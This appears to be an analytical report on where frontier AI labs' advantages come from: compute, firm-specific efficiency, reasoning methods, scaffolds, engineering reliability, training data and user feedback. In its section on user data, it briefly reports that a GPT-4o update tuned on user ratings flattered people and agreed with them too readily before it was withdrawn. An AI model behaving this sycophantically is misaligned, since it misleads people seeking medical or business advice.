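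Both arguments can be right at different times. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present scale in about 20 months, and could then see the same effect in its own experiments. A secret architecture could therefore give a laboratory a valuable lead, but probably not a permanent one unless the laboratory's compute kept growing faster than everyone else's.

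Some investors are betting that new ideas will matter more again. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview and had revealed little about its work.

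### Who gained most from the published design?

The transformer produced the largest gain in these experiments, and Google published it openly. Almost anyone could then build one, but the companies that could afford the most training compute benefited most. On the fitted curves, a developer with 10²² FLOP gets a gain about 20 times as large as one with 10¹⁸.

If a method's gain grows with scale, keeping it secret mainly protects a laboratory from rivals of similar size, because a rival with little compute can't use most of the gain. Keeping a fixed 2-fold gain secret also protects the laboratory from small rivals, because the method would halve the compute they need. Gundlach and colleagues found modest fixed gains, but they tested only methods published up to 2023. Unpublished methods may account for some of the differences between companies.

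Know-how can also matter in a way that compute-equivalent gain does not measure. Patel and Han argue that the main value of much research on models was to make very large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A method that keeps 100,000 chips working may show no gain in an experiment on eight, but without such methods, a company with plenty of chips could never reach the scale at which the transformer helps most.

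## Do some developers get more from the same computing power?

Some developers probably get several times more performance than others from the same amount of training compute. It is much harder to say which of the leading laboratories do, because they keep their compute secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure such differences. The three MIT researchers found real differences between companies, but concluded that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That percentage mostly reflects how much compute grew over about two years, so it is of little use for comparing two rivals with similar compute on the same date.

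### Separating know-how from compute

The researchers collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They calculated each model's training compute as 6ND and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + company + model

Here y is the share of questions a model gets right, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1.39 for 80% and 2.20 for 90%.

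C is the training compute, and β is the gain from using ten times as much of it. The estimate for β is 0.789, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. The period term is the same for all models released in one of three stretches of roughly a year or less, so it captures methods that spread across the field. The company term is the same for all of a company's models and captures developer-specific efficiency, or "secret sauce". The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

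This formula converts an effect in log-odds into a compute-equivalent gain, or compute factor, M:

M = 10^(effect/0.789)

The period effect for the latest models is 0.692, so M is 10^0.877, or 7.5. A developer in late 2022 or early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last period. The table gives M for the ten companies that the researchers estimated separately, compared with small developers outside this group. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

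| Developer | Company effect | Compute factor | Rough 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI, a Chinese start-up | 1.071 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
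| Meta | 0.535 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide that they are almost useless. On these numbers, OpenAI could be five times less efficient than a small developer or hundreds of times more efficient. The true uncertainty is even larger, because the ranges leave out any uncertainty in β. So the study gives good evidence that companies differ, but hardly any about the companies people most want to compare.

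The comparison group is also strange. Most of the 809 entries come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where 770 entries share only 211 base models. Many are fine-tuned versions, which someone other than the original developer made by training an existing model a little further. The researchers assigned each of these versions the token count of its base model, so a hobbyist's adaptation of Llama counts as though the hobbyist had used all the compute Meta used to train Llama. A company's lead over "small developers" is therefore partly a lead over people who never pre-trained a model.

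### How much of the variation do companies explain?

The researchers used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each factor contributed. They added compute, period and company to the equation in every possible order, measured how much each improved the fit, and averaged the results. The order matters because the factors overlap. OpenAI's models, for example, tend to use a lot of compute, so if compute were always added before company, any improvement in fit that either could explain would be attributed to compute.

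Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in log-odds and the model term explained 47%. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45% and the model term 36%. When the researchers split those 122 models at the median compute, the model term explained 32% of the variation in the lower-compute half and 39% in the higher-compute half. Depending on the sample, the company explained 14% to 34% of the variation, and progress common to the whole field explained 3% to 10%.

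Models from the same company differ widely in how efficiently they use compute, which is a problem for the idea of a stable company recipe. After allowing for company, period and compute, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. This gap is larger than the gap between most pairs of companies in the table. If a laboratory had know-how that reliably made models better, its own models would probably be more alike.

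Some of that spread comes from companies building models for different purposes. A model tuned for programming may do badly on a general exam without being a failure. The spread was wider, at 186-fold, on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, probably because only some developers worked hard on mathematics. Efficiency may also have improved during the period, which a fixed company term can't capture. Any mistake in a model's compute figure also ends up in the model term.

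### The uncounted compute of teacher models

Nvidia and Microsoft, the two companies at the top of the table, both made small models with help from larger "teacher" models. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models in their definition of secret sauce, but they count only the compute used to train the smaller model.

As their main example of growing efficiency, the researchers looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after the correction for guessing. Early in the sample, this was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. Later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, trained with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. They attribute this reduction about equally to shared progress (0.7 in log-odds) and company effects (0.8). With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

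But Nvidia made Minitron 4B from a larger model, one with 15 billion parameters that it had trained on 8 trillion tokens. It cut that model down to about 4 billion parameters, then trained the smaller model on another 94 billion tokens, using the original as a teacher. By the 6ND rule, this last step took about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is the figure in the study. Training the original model took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 300 times as much. If both are counted, Minitron needed more compute than Flan-UL2, rather than a fiftieth as much.

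Nvidia can use the large model to make many small ones, so it would be unfair to count all the computing power that trained it against Minitron. The technique isn't trivial either, but a rival that knew exactly how Nvidia did this would still need a good 15-billion-parameter model to start from. Microsoft's Phi models also relied on larger models, including OpenAI's, because Microsoft trained them partly on textbook-style passages and exercises that those models wrote. Such material is also especially good preparation for an exam like MMLU-Pro.

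A company's efficiency can also depend, less visibly, on compute it used earlier. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute, compared with 12.3% at Zhipu AI and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI thus used more than nine times as much compute on experiments and other development work as on the runs that produced its released models. If those experiments led to a better training recipe, the benefit would appear in the regression as a company effect, even though it took compute to achieve.

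### Does compute explain 80–90% at the frontier?

Mertens and colleagues examined progress at the frontier by comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole rise, while shared progress added 0.7 and the change of company added 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3, meaning GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B was for a Meta model.

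The 80–90% figure comes from a slightly different calculation, in which the researchers worked out each term's share of a model's performance. Compute's share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes the result more strongly, calling this performance "explained by scale alone".

Much depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has never disclosed. The study's figure is 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as for Llama 2 70B. For 16 closed models, the researchers relied on estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by Alan D. Thompson (not the Thompson of the MIT study). He guesses a model's parameter count and multiplies it by an assumed number of tokens per parameter. These guesses can be very loose. For a later model, the site's *GPT-5* page gives a range of 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters.

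Other estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are much lower. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 90 to 165 days. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the total would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a separate list of large models, Epoch AI gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it inferred from GPT-4.5's test scores. In the table, β stays at 0.789 and only the compute estimate changes.

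| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Compute's contribution to the rise of 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The study's figure | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000-fold | 2.9 |
| Chips and days, high end | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 720-fold | 2.3 |
| Chips and days, low end | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 160-fold | 1.7 |
| Test scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 80-fold | 1.5 |

The last row deserves the least weight, because inferring compute from scores already assumes something about efficiency. Compute is still the largest single contribution in that row, but it no longer explains everything. At the low end of the chip estimate, GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency shrinks from −1.3 to about −0.2.

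The results also depend on the choice of β. When the researchers looked only at the larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added just 0.467 to the log-odds. With that figure and the study's own estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, compute would contribute 1.7, shared progress 0.8 and the change of company 0.7. The company's contribution would then be more than twice as large as in the main result.

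The researchers checked their conclusion by dropping all 16 models with estimated compute, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period. Compute was again the biggest contributor, at +1.5. But this check seems to contain two errors. First, the published contributions sum to 1.2, while the total is given as 2.5 and the rise from 30.2% to 73.2% is 1.8. Second, the study gives DeepSeek-V3's compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which fits the 6ND rule only if N includes all 671 billion parameters.

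DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is an eighteenth of the study's figure and close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which was built on it. That is only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B used. At a β of 0.789, this difference would explain about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise, and better methods or data would have to explain most of the rest. The study's overestimate is probably also part of the reason DeepSeek is at the bottom of the table of companies.

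### Rivals on the same date

Even if the 5,000-fold growth were exactly right, it would not tell anyone how much know-how matters in competition. When two companies release models in the same period, shared progress cancels out and the equation becomes

difference = 0.789 × log₁₀(C₁/C₂) + difference in company effects + difference in model effects

If the two used equal compute, the first term is zero, so none of the gap between them comes from compute. Suppose a model scores 80%. A rival with twice the compute and the same efficiency would score 83.5%, and a rival with the same compute and three times the efficiency would score 85.4%. Even if compute had driven nearly all of the progress over the previous two years, the more efficient company would still have the better model.

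The results for larger models allow a rough comparison of developers' efficiency. OpenAI's effect exceeds Meta's by 0.698, and dividing by 0.467 gives an efficiency gap of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 31-fold. The gap between OpenAI and Google is about 4-fold, and xAI and Anthropic are both within a factor of two of OpenAI. DeepSeek ranks last in the main results, but here it is about level with Google and well ahead of Meta.

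These ratios are uncertain. The researchers give no standard errors for differences between two named companies, and the figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI depend on guesses about compute. Random errors in compute also tend to make β look smaller than it is, which inflates every factor because β is in the denominator. But if the study overstates OpenAI's compute, it understates OpenAI's efficiency.

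Comparing individual models can show differences in efficiency more clearly. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a week before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Claude 3.4 × 10²⁵, though Claude's figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. If the two were equally efficient, Grok 3, with nearly 14 times the compute, should have led by about ten points on MMLU-Pro, but both answered about 80% of the questions correctly without extended reasoning. Epoch AI also describes Grok 3 as probably inefficient for its size, whereas the regression ranks xAI highest among developers of larger models.

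A more recent comparison also suggests, though less clearly, that some developers get more from the same computing power. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On software engineering, Claude led 167 to 164. Yet Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic may have better methods, or it may have used a larger share of its chips for training while OpenAI used more of its chips to serve customers. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations without knowing how much compute each training run used.

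Scores can also make a real advantage look trivial. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with a maximum, a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, as long as both benefit from better hardware and methods. A model that gets 99.9% of answers right is less than one point ahead of one that gets 99%, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes, which may matter a great deal to a customer who has to check every answer.

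### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data did not include the compute that such models use while answering. Adding these models back did not change the Shapley shares. It did make progress at the frontier depend less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

Reasoning methods became much more important soon after the sample ended. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, with a smaller final training run. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

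In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI probably could not apply the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 in time, because that would have required more experiments and post-training data than it had. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up post-training.

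Epoch estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That makes it unlikely that larger training runs drove almost all of the progress at the frontier. OpenAI's total spending on research compute did grow, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. So compute may have mattered just as much as before, but with a larger share going to finding better methods rather than to the final training run.

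Only OpenAI had the roughly ten-fold saving for the few months before rivals had reasoning models too, and at least one of those models seems to have been more efficient. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times as much as DeepSeek-R1, which did about as well in competition mathematics. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added little compute in post-training.

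### The software around the model

A company can also gain efficiency after training, through the scaffold (or harness) around the model. MMLU-Pro measures little of this gain, because the model only has to answer a question. Fogelson's team lists private data, secret algorithms, and a company's combination of model, hardware and scaffold among the advantages that might not spread to the rest of the industry.

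As evidence for scaffolds, they cite *Just a wrapper?* (June 2026), in which Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The paper uses results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records models' accuracy and cost on tasks such as programming, web browsing and reproducing scientific results. In the most extreme cases, switching to a specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

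The researchers predicted each score from the benchmark and the amount spent, then added the identity of either the model or the scaffold. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more. This comparison depends on the few scaffolds in the data, so it doesn't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models. Most of the specialised scaffolds were built for a single benchmark and might do poorly on others, and the usual alternative was one particular general-purpose scaffold.

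A controlled experiment also found that the choice of scaffold has a large effect. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models from three companies with three different scaffolds on the same tasks, which require looking things up and reasoning in several steps. Changing the scaffold moved the accuracy of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by as much as 28 percentage points. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance, which makes it less likely that the result was simply the most striking of many comparisons.

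Whether a company's scaffold works best with its own models matters more for competition between laboratories. On GAIA, the set of tasks that Starace used, Gundlach and colleagues found that the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on one benchmark. The researchers speculate that Anthropic could train Claude by reinforcement learning inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, so that each improves the other. A rival that copied the scaffold would then get only part of the benefit. Their data can't show whether this happens, and neither can Starace's experiment, because it used generic scaffolds with every model. A better test would run several companies' models in each company's scaffold and check whether the models do unusually well in the scaffold made by their own developer.

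## How well do computing power, data and engineering hold off competitors?

Computing power keeps out more competitors than data or engineering does. Few companies can pay for as much as the leaders use, and OpenAI's supply of computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Most data costs much less to match. Engineering skill also costs much less than chips, but a company without enough of it can spend billions and still fall behind, as Meta did in 2025.

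### What the leaders' computing power costs

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five laboratories were using in December 2025. It measured this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work.

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
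| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These figures include the chips that serve customers, which made up about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time. Its chips drew about 0.2 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so its computing power grew faster than its electricity use, about 17-fold.

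A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, a rival would need about $72 billion to build the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Renting, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for almost all their computing power, is also expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing even faster, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

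Anthropic's future commitments are larger still. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took a range of $542 billion to $567 billion from the prospectus Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. The difference probably comes from deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and data centre leases worth $125.2 billion, which would raise Forlini's range to between $788 billion and $813 billion.

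Frontier laboratories pay for much of their computing power with revenue from customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. It still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz. A start-up with equally good training methods but no customers would have to persuade investors to pay for all of its compute.

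Even Anthropic doesn't fully control its supply of computing power. Most of it comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have invested in Anthropic but also compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could serve their own needs first, and could use what they learn about its business to compete with it. It is therefore starting to lease its own data centres.

### Chip supply and export controls

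Even companies with enough money can't always get chips immediately. In 2025, factories could make enough processors but ran short of high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of an AI chip, up from 52% in early 2024. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fall short of demand.

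The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold, so it takes a rising share of the new supply and leaves a smaller share for others. That can't go on forever, but the eventual limit does little to help a small company that needs chips now.

Large technology companies are in a better position because they already own chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The world then had more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, and either could move chips to its AI laboratory from other parts of the business.

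Chinese laboratories also face a legal barrier. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened access again in November 2026. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or use domestic ones, but enforcement could cut off the first two options, and China is behind in making its own chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less certain about later years.

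An advantage in computing power fades quickly unless its owner keeps buying chips. By January 2026, Nvidia's newer B300 chip accounted for most of the company's AI revenue, and the H100 for less than a tenth. Companies can still use old H100s for experiments or to serve customers. But if a company matched the leader today and then stopped buying while the leader's supply quadrupled each year, it would have a quarter of the leader's computing power after one year and a sixteenth after two.

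The owner also needs a good use for the chips. SpaceX rents some of the computing power meant for xAI to two of that laboratory's rivals, Anthropic and Google. *The Money Machine*, a newsletter on the AI business, attributes this to overbuilding and a slump in the use of xAI's Grok.

### How experiments turn computing power into know-how

The table shows the estimated split of three companies' research compute between final training runs and everything else. The estimates come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

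| Company and period | All research compute | Final runs | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | $109 million |

"Everything else" includes small trials, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Much of it pays for finding out what works. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a new data filter improves a model. Two runs with identical settings give slightly different scores because each starts from random numbers, so the engineer has to repeat the comparison. A standard rule for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain is

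runs of each version = 16 × (noise / gain)²

If the noise (the standard deviation between identical runs) is half a point and the filter adds half a point, the engineer needs about 16 runs with the filter and 16 without it. If the filter adds only a quarter of a point, the engineer needs about 64 of each. A laboratory with four times as much compute for experiments can therefore detect gains half as large. Small gains add up, and twenty changes that each save 1% of the compute would together save about 18%.

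Laboratories learn from experiments what to avoid, and large experiments can show that a method works even if it looked useless in small tests. A company that starts with more chips can run more and larger experiments, so it can end up with more know-how as well. Its lead in know-how is easier to lose than its lead in chips, because a competitor who learns the results doesn't need to repeat the experiments.

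If followers could copy most of what they needed, they should be able to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share seems to be more than twice OpenAI's, but leaving out its Hailuo video models reduces it to about 12%, roughly the same as Zhipu AI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. They also point out that chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, so the difference in actual computation is smaller than the difference in spending.

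### What good engineering saves

A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND rule. How long this takes depends on utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

The table assumes chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a rent of $2 an hour.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 10,000 chips |
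| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 8.3 million | $17 million | 35 days |
| 20% | 16.7 million | $33 million | 69 days |

For pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Over those ranges, the same run would cost from $14 million to $67 million. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time writing out its attempts.

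Chips lose time mainly by waiting for data from memory or from one another. In 2024 engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported 55% utilisation on 12,288 chips, about a third more than they got from Nvidia's open-source training software. That is like getting a third more chips at no extra cost, which is worth more to a company that already has many. At Anthropic's current spending, making every chip do 10% more useful work would save about $900 million a quarter.

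Nvidia gave its H800 chip slower connections to neighbouring chips to comply with American export rules, and DeepSeek's engineers had to work around this. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication, and arranged the calculations so that the rest could keep working while data moved. American laboratories with faster connections had less reason to do this.

Failures are the other big source of waste. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 contains one of the fullest public records of them. Over 54 days on 16,384 chips, Meta's largest run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Faulty chips and faulty chip memory caused nearly half of the stops. Meta still kept the run going more than 90% of the time, and its engineers had to do substantial manual work only three times.

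Meta published the logbook of an earlier model, OPT-175B, which it trained on 992 chips in late 2021. Over about two months, its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. The logs from *K2-Horizon* record a harder kind of failure, in which the machines kept working but the model's error repeatedly rose sharply.

When a machine fails, the whole run usually goes back to its last saved checkpoint. Saving often wastes time, but saving rarely means losing more work. A rule of thumb from 1974 balances the two:

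best interval = √(2sm)

share of time lost = √(2s/m)

Here s is the time it takes to save and m is the average time between failures. If saving takes one minute and the run fails every 186 minutes, as Llama 3's did, engineers should save about every 19 minutes and will lose about 10% of the run's time. With 100,000 chips of the same reliability, a failure would come about every half hour and the loss would rise to about a quarter. Engineers would have to cut the saving time to about ten seconds to get back to 10%. The rule leaves out restart time, which makes large runs even harder.

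A newcomer can get some training software free from Nvidia and from DeepSeek, which released parts of its own in February 2025. But few people have run a job on 100,000 chips, and the surest way to get their experience is to hire them. That experience probably stays useful for longer than any one chip, although each new generation of hardware forces engineers to rewrite some of the code. Anthropic uses four families of chips and has built software that assigns jobs among them. It told investors that this took "years of significant investment to build".

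### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training V3 had taken 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many people took this as the cost of building a frontier model from scratch. A month later, after R1 came out, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

The computing figures for DeepSeek's V3 are plausible. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.66 million chip-hours, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each H800 chip. This is about 35% of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, although DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster.

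But DeepSeek stated clearly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, data and the price of buying the chips. If V3's final run accounted for the same share of research compute as the final runs at OpenAI, Zhipu AI or MiniMax, all the compute behind V3 would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek also benefited from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had already built a cluster of about 10,000 older Nvidia chips.

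Later disclosures need the same care, because developers count different things.

| Model | Chip-hours | Approximate rental cost | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million | $5.6 million | Pre-training and post-training |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, from Nvidia | 140,000 | $280,000 | Reasoning phase only |
| MiniMax-M1 | 260,000 | $535,000 | Reinforcement learning only |
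| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 | Training on top of V3 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.4 million | $2.75 million | Pre-training and post-training |

The Nemotron figure comes from The Decoder, and the others come from the developers' own reports. Microsoft's newer MAI-Thinking-1 used about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $9 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Many companies can therefore afford one good final run, but far fewer can also afford the experiments leading up to it, a much larger run afterwards, and enough chips to serve millions of customers.

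### What training data costs

Public text gives laboratories little protection from competitors. In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, a free collection of about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web pages. Its researchers used about 80,000 chip-hours on experiments to choose the filters, which would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour. More websites now block AI crawlers, which gives some advantage to companies that collected pages earlier, but older public archives are still available.

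Licensed text costs more, although not much by the standards of a leading laboratory. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, and Meta agreed in 2026 to pay News Corp up to a reported $50 million a year. Publishers usually want to sell the same text to several AI companies, so a competitor can often buy it too. Books may be cheaper still. A judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought and scanned, and a competitor could do the same for roughly the price of a second-hand copy and the labour of scanning it. Anthropic's later $1.5 billion settlement in the same case, about $3,000 a book, was for pirated copies.

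Expert-written material costs more, at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading laboratory. Mercor said in 2025 that it paid its contractors an average of $85 an hour. At that rate, an example that takes three hours to write costs $255 before Mercor's fee, and 100,000 of them cost about $26 million. A follower can hire the same kinds of experts, but at first it doesn't know which examples will help, and it can waste a lot of money finding out.

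Reinforcement learning environments have become a major purchase too. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. In interviews Epoch AI published in January 2026, people in the business said a single task usually cost between $200 and $2,000. But a developer can generate tasks automatically. DeepSeek built more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for its V3.2 model in 2025, and used automated agents to make many of them.

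Environments wear out as models improve. In the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1, the model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts at a problem. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance of a useful mix is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 50%, a useful mix is almost certain. At p = 99%, the chance is only 15%, so most of the compute used on the task is wasted. The chance is also 15% at p = 1%, so a weaker developer could steal a leader's hardest environments and get very little out of them. Laboratories have to keep buying or making tasks at the right difficulty for their latest model.

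### Do users make models better?

User interactions are the one kind of data that a rival can't simply buy from a supplier. If more users led to a better model, and a better model attracted more users, the leader could keep pulling ahead. This works for some products. Cursor, the coding tool, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Cursor needed about two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one.

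SpaceX has since agreed to buy Cursor for as much as $60 billion, according to *The Money Machine*. Cursor's record of how programmers use AI must be attractive to a company that wants to compete with Claude Code, though the price also covers Cursor's customers, staff and software. Anthropic also seems to value such data. In August 2025 it changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats of people who did not opt out.

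The evidence is much weaker for general-purpose models. In April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A programmer can tell at once whether an autocomplete suggestion is useful, but someone who asks for medical or business advice may like a bad answer.

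The number of users a laboratory has is also a poor predictor of how good its models are. DeepSeek had few users when it built R1. Meta had billions of people on its apps when it released the disappointing Llama 4, while Anthropic has at times led in coding with far fewer users than ChatGPT. Business customers, whose work is often the most useful for training, usually forbid laboratories from training on their data. User data may matter more now that agents carry out long tasks, because a laboratory can see whether the code ran or the customer had to correct it. So far, though, leading laboratories have benefited more from the revenue users bring in than from their data.

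### What a rival would have to copy

The table ranks the inputs from hardest to easiest to copy. The times are rough judgements for a company that already has money and a competent team.

| Input | Cost to copy | Time to copy | How it loses value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A leader's computing power | $38 billion per gigawatt to build, or tens of billions a year to rent | One to three years | Quickly, unless the owner keeps buying |
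| A large base of active users | Up to $60 billion in Cursor's case | Years, or months through a purchase | Each new model needs fresh feedback |
| The record of past experiments | Up to several billion dollars without hints, much less with them | Months to years | When rivals learn the results or the design changes |
| Engineers who can run very large jobs | Hundreds of millions to billions | About a year | Slowly |
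| Expert examples and environments | Up to about $2 billion a year | Months | As models master the tasks |
| Licensed text | Tens to hundreds of millions a year | Months | Slowly, except for news |
| Public text | Under $1 million to prepare from existing archives | Weeks | Hardly at all |

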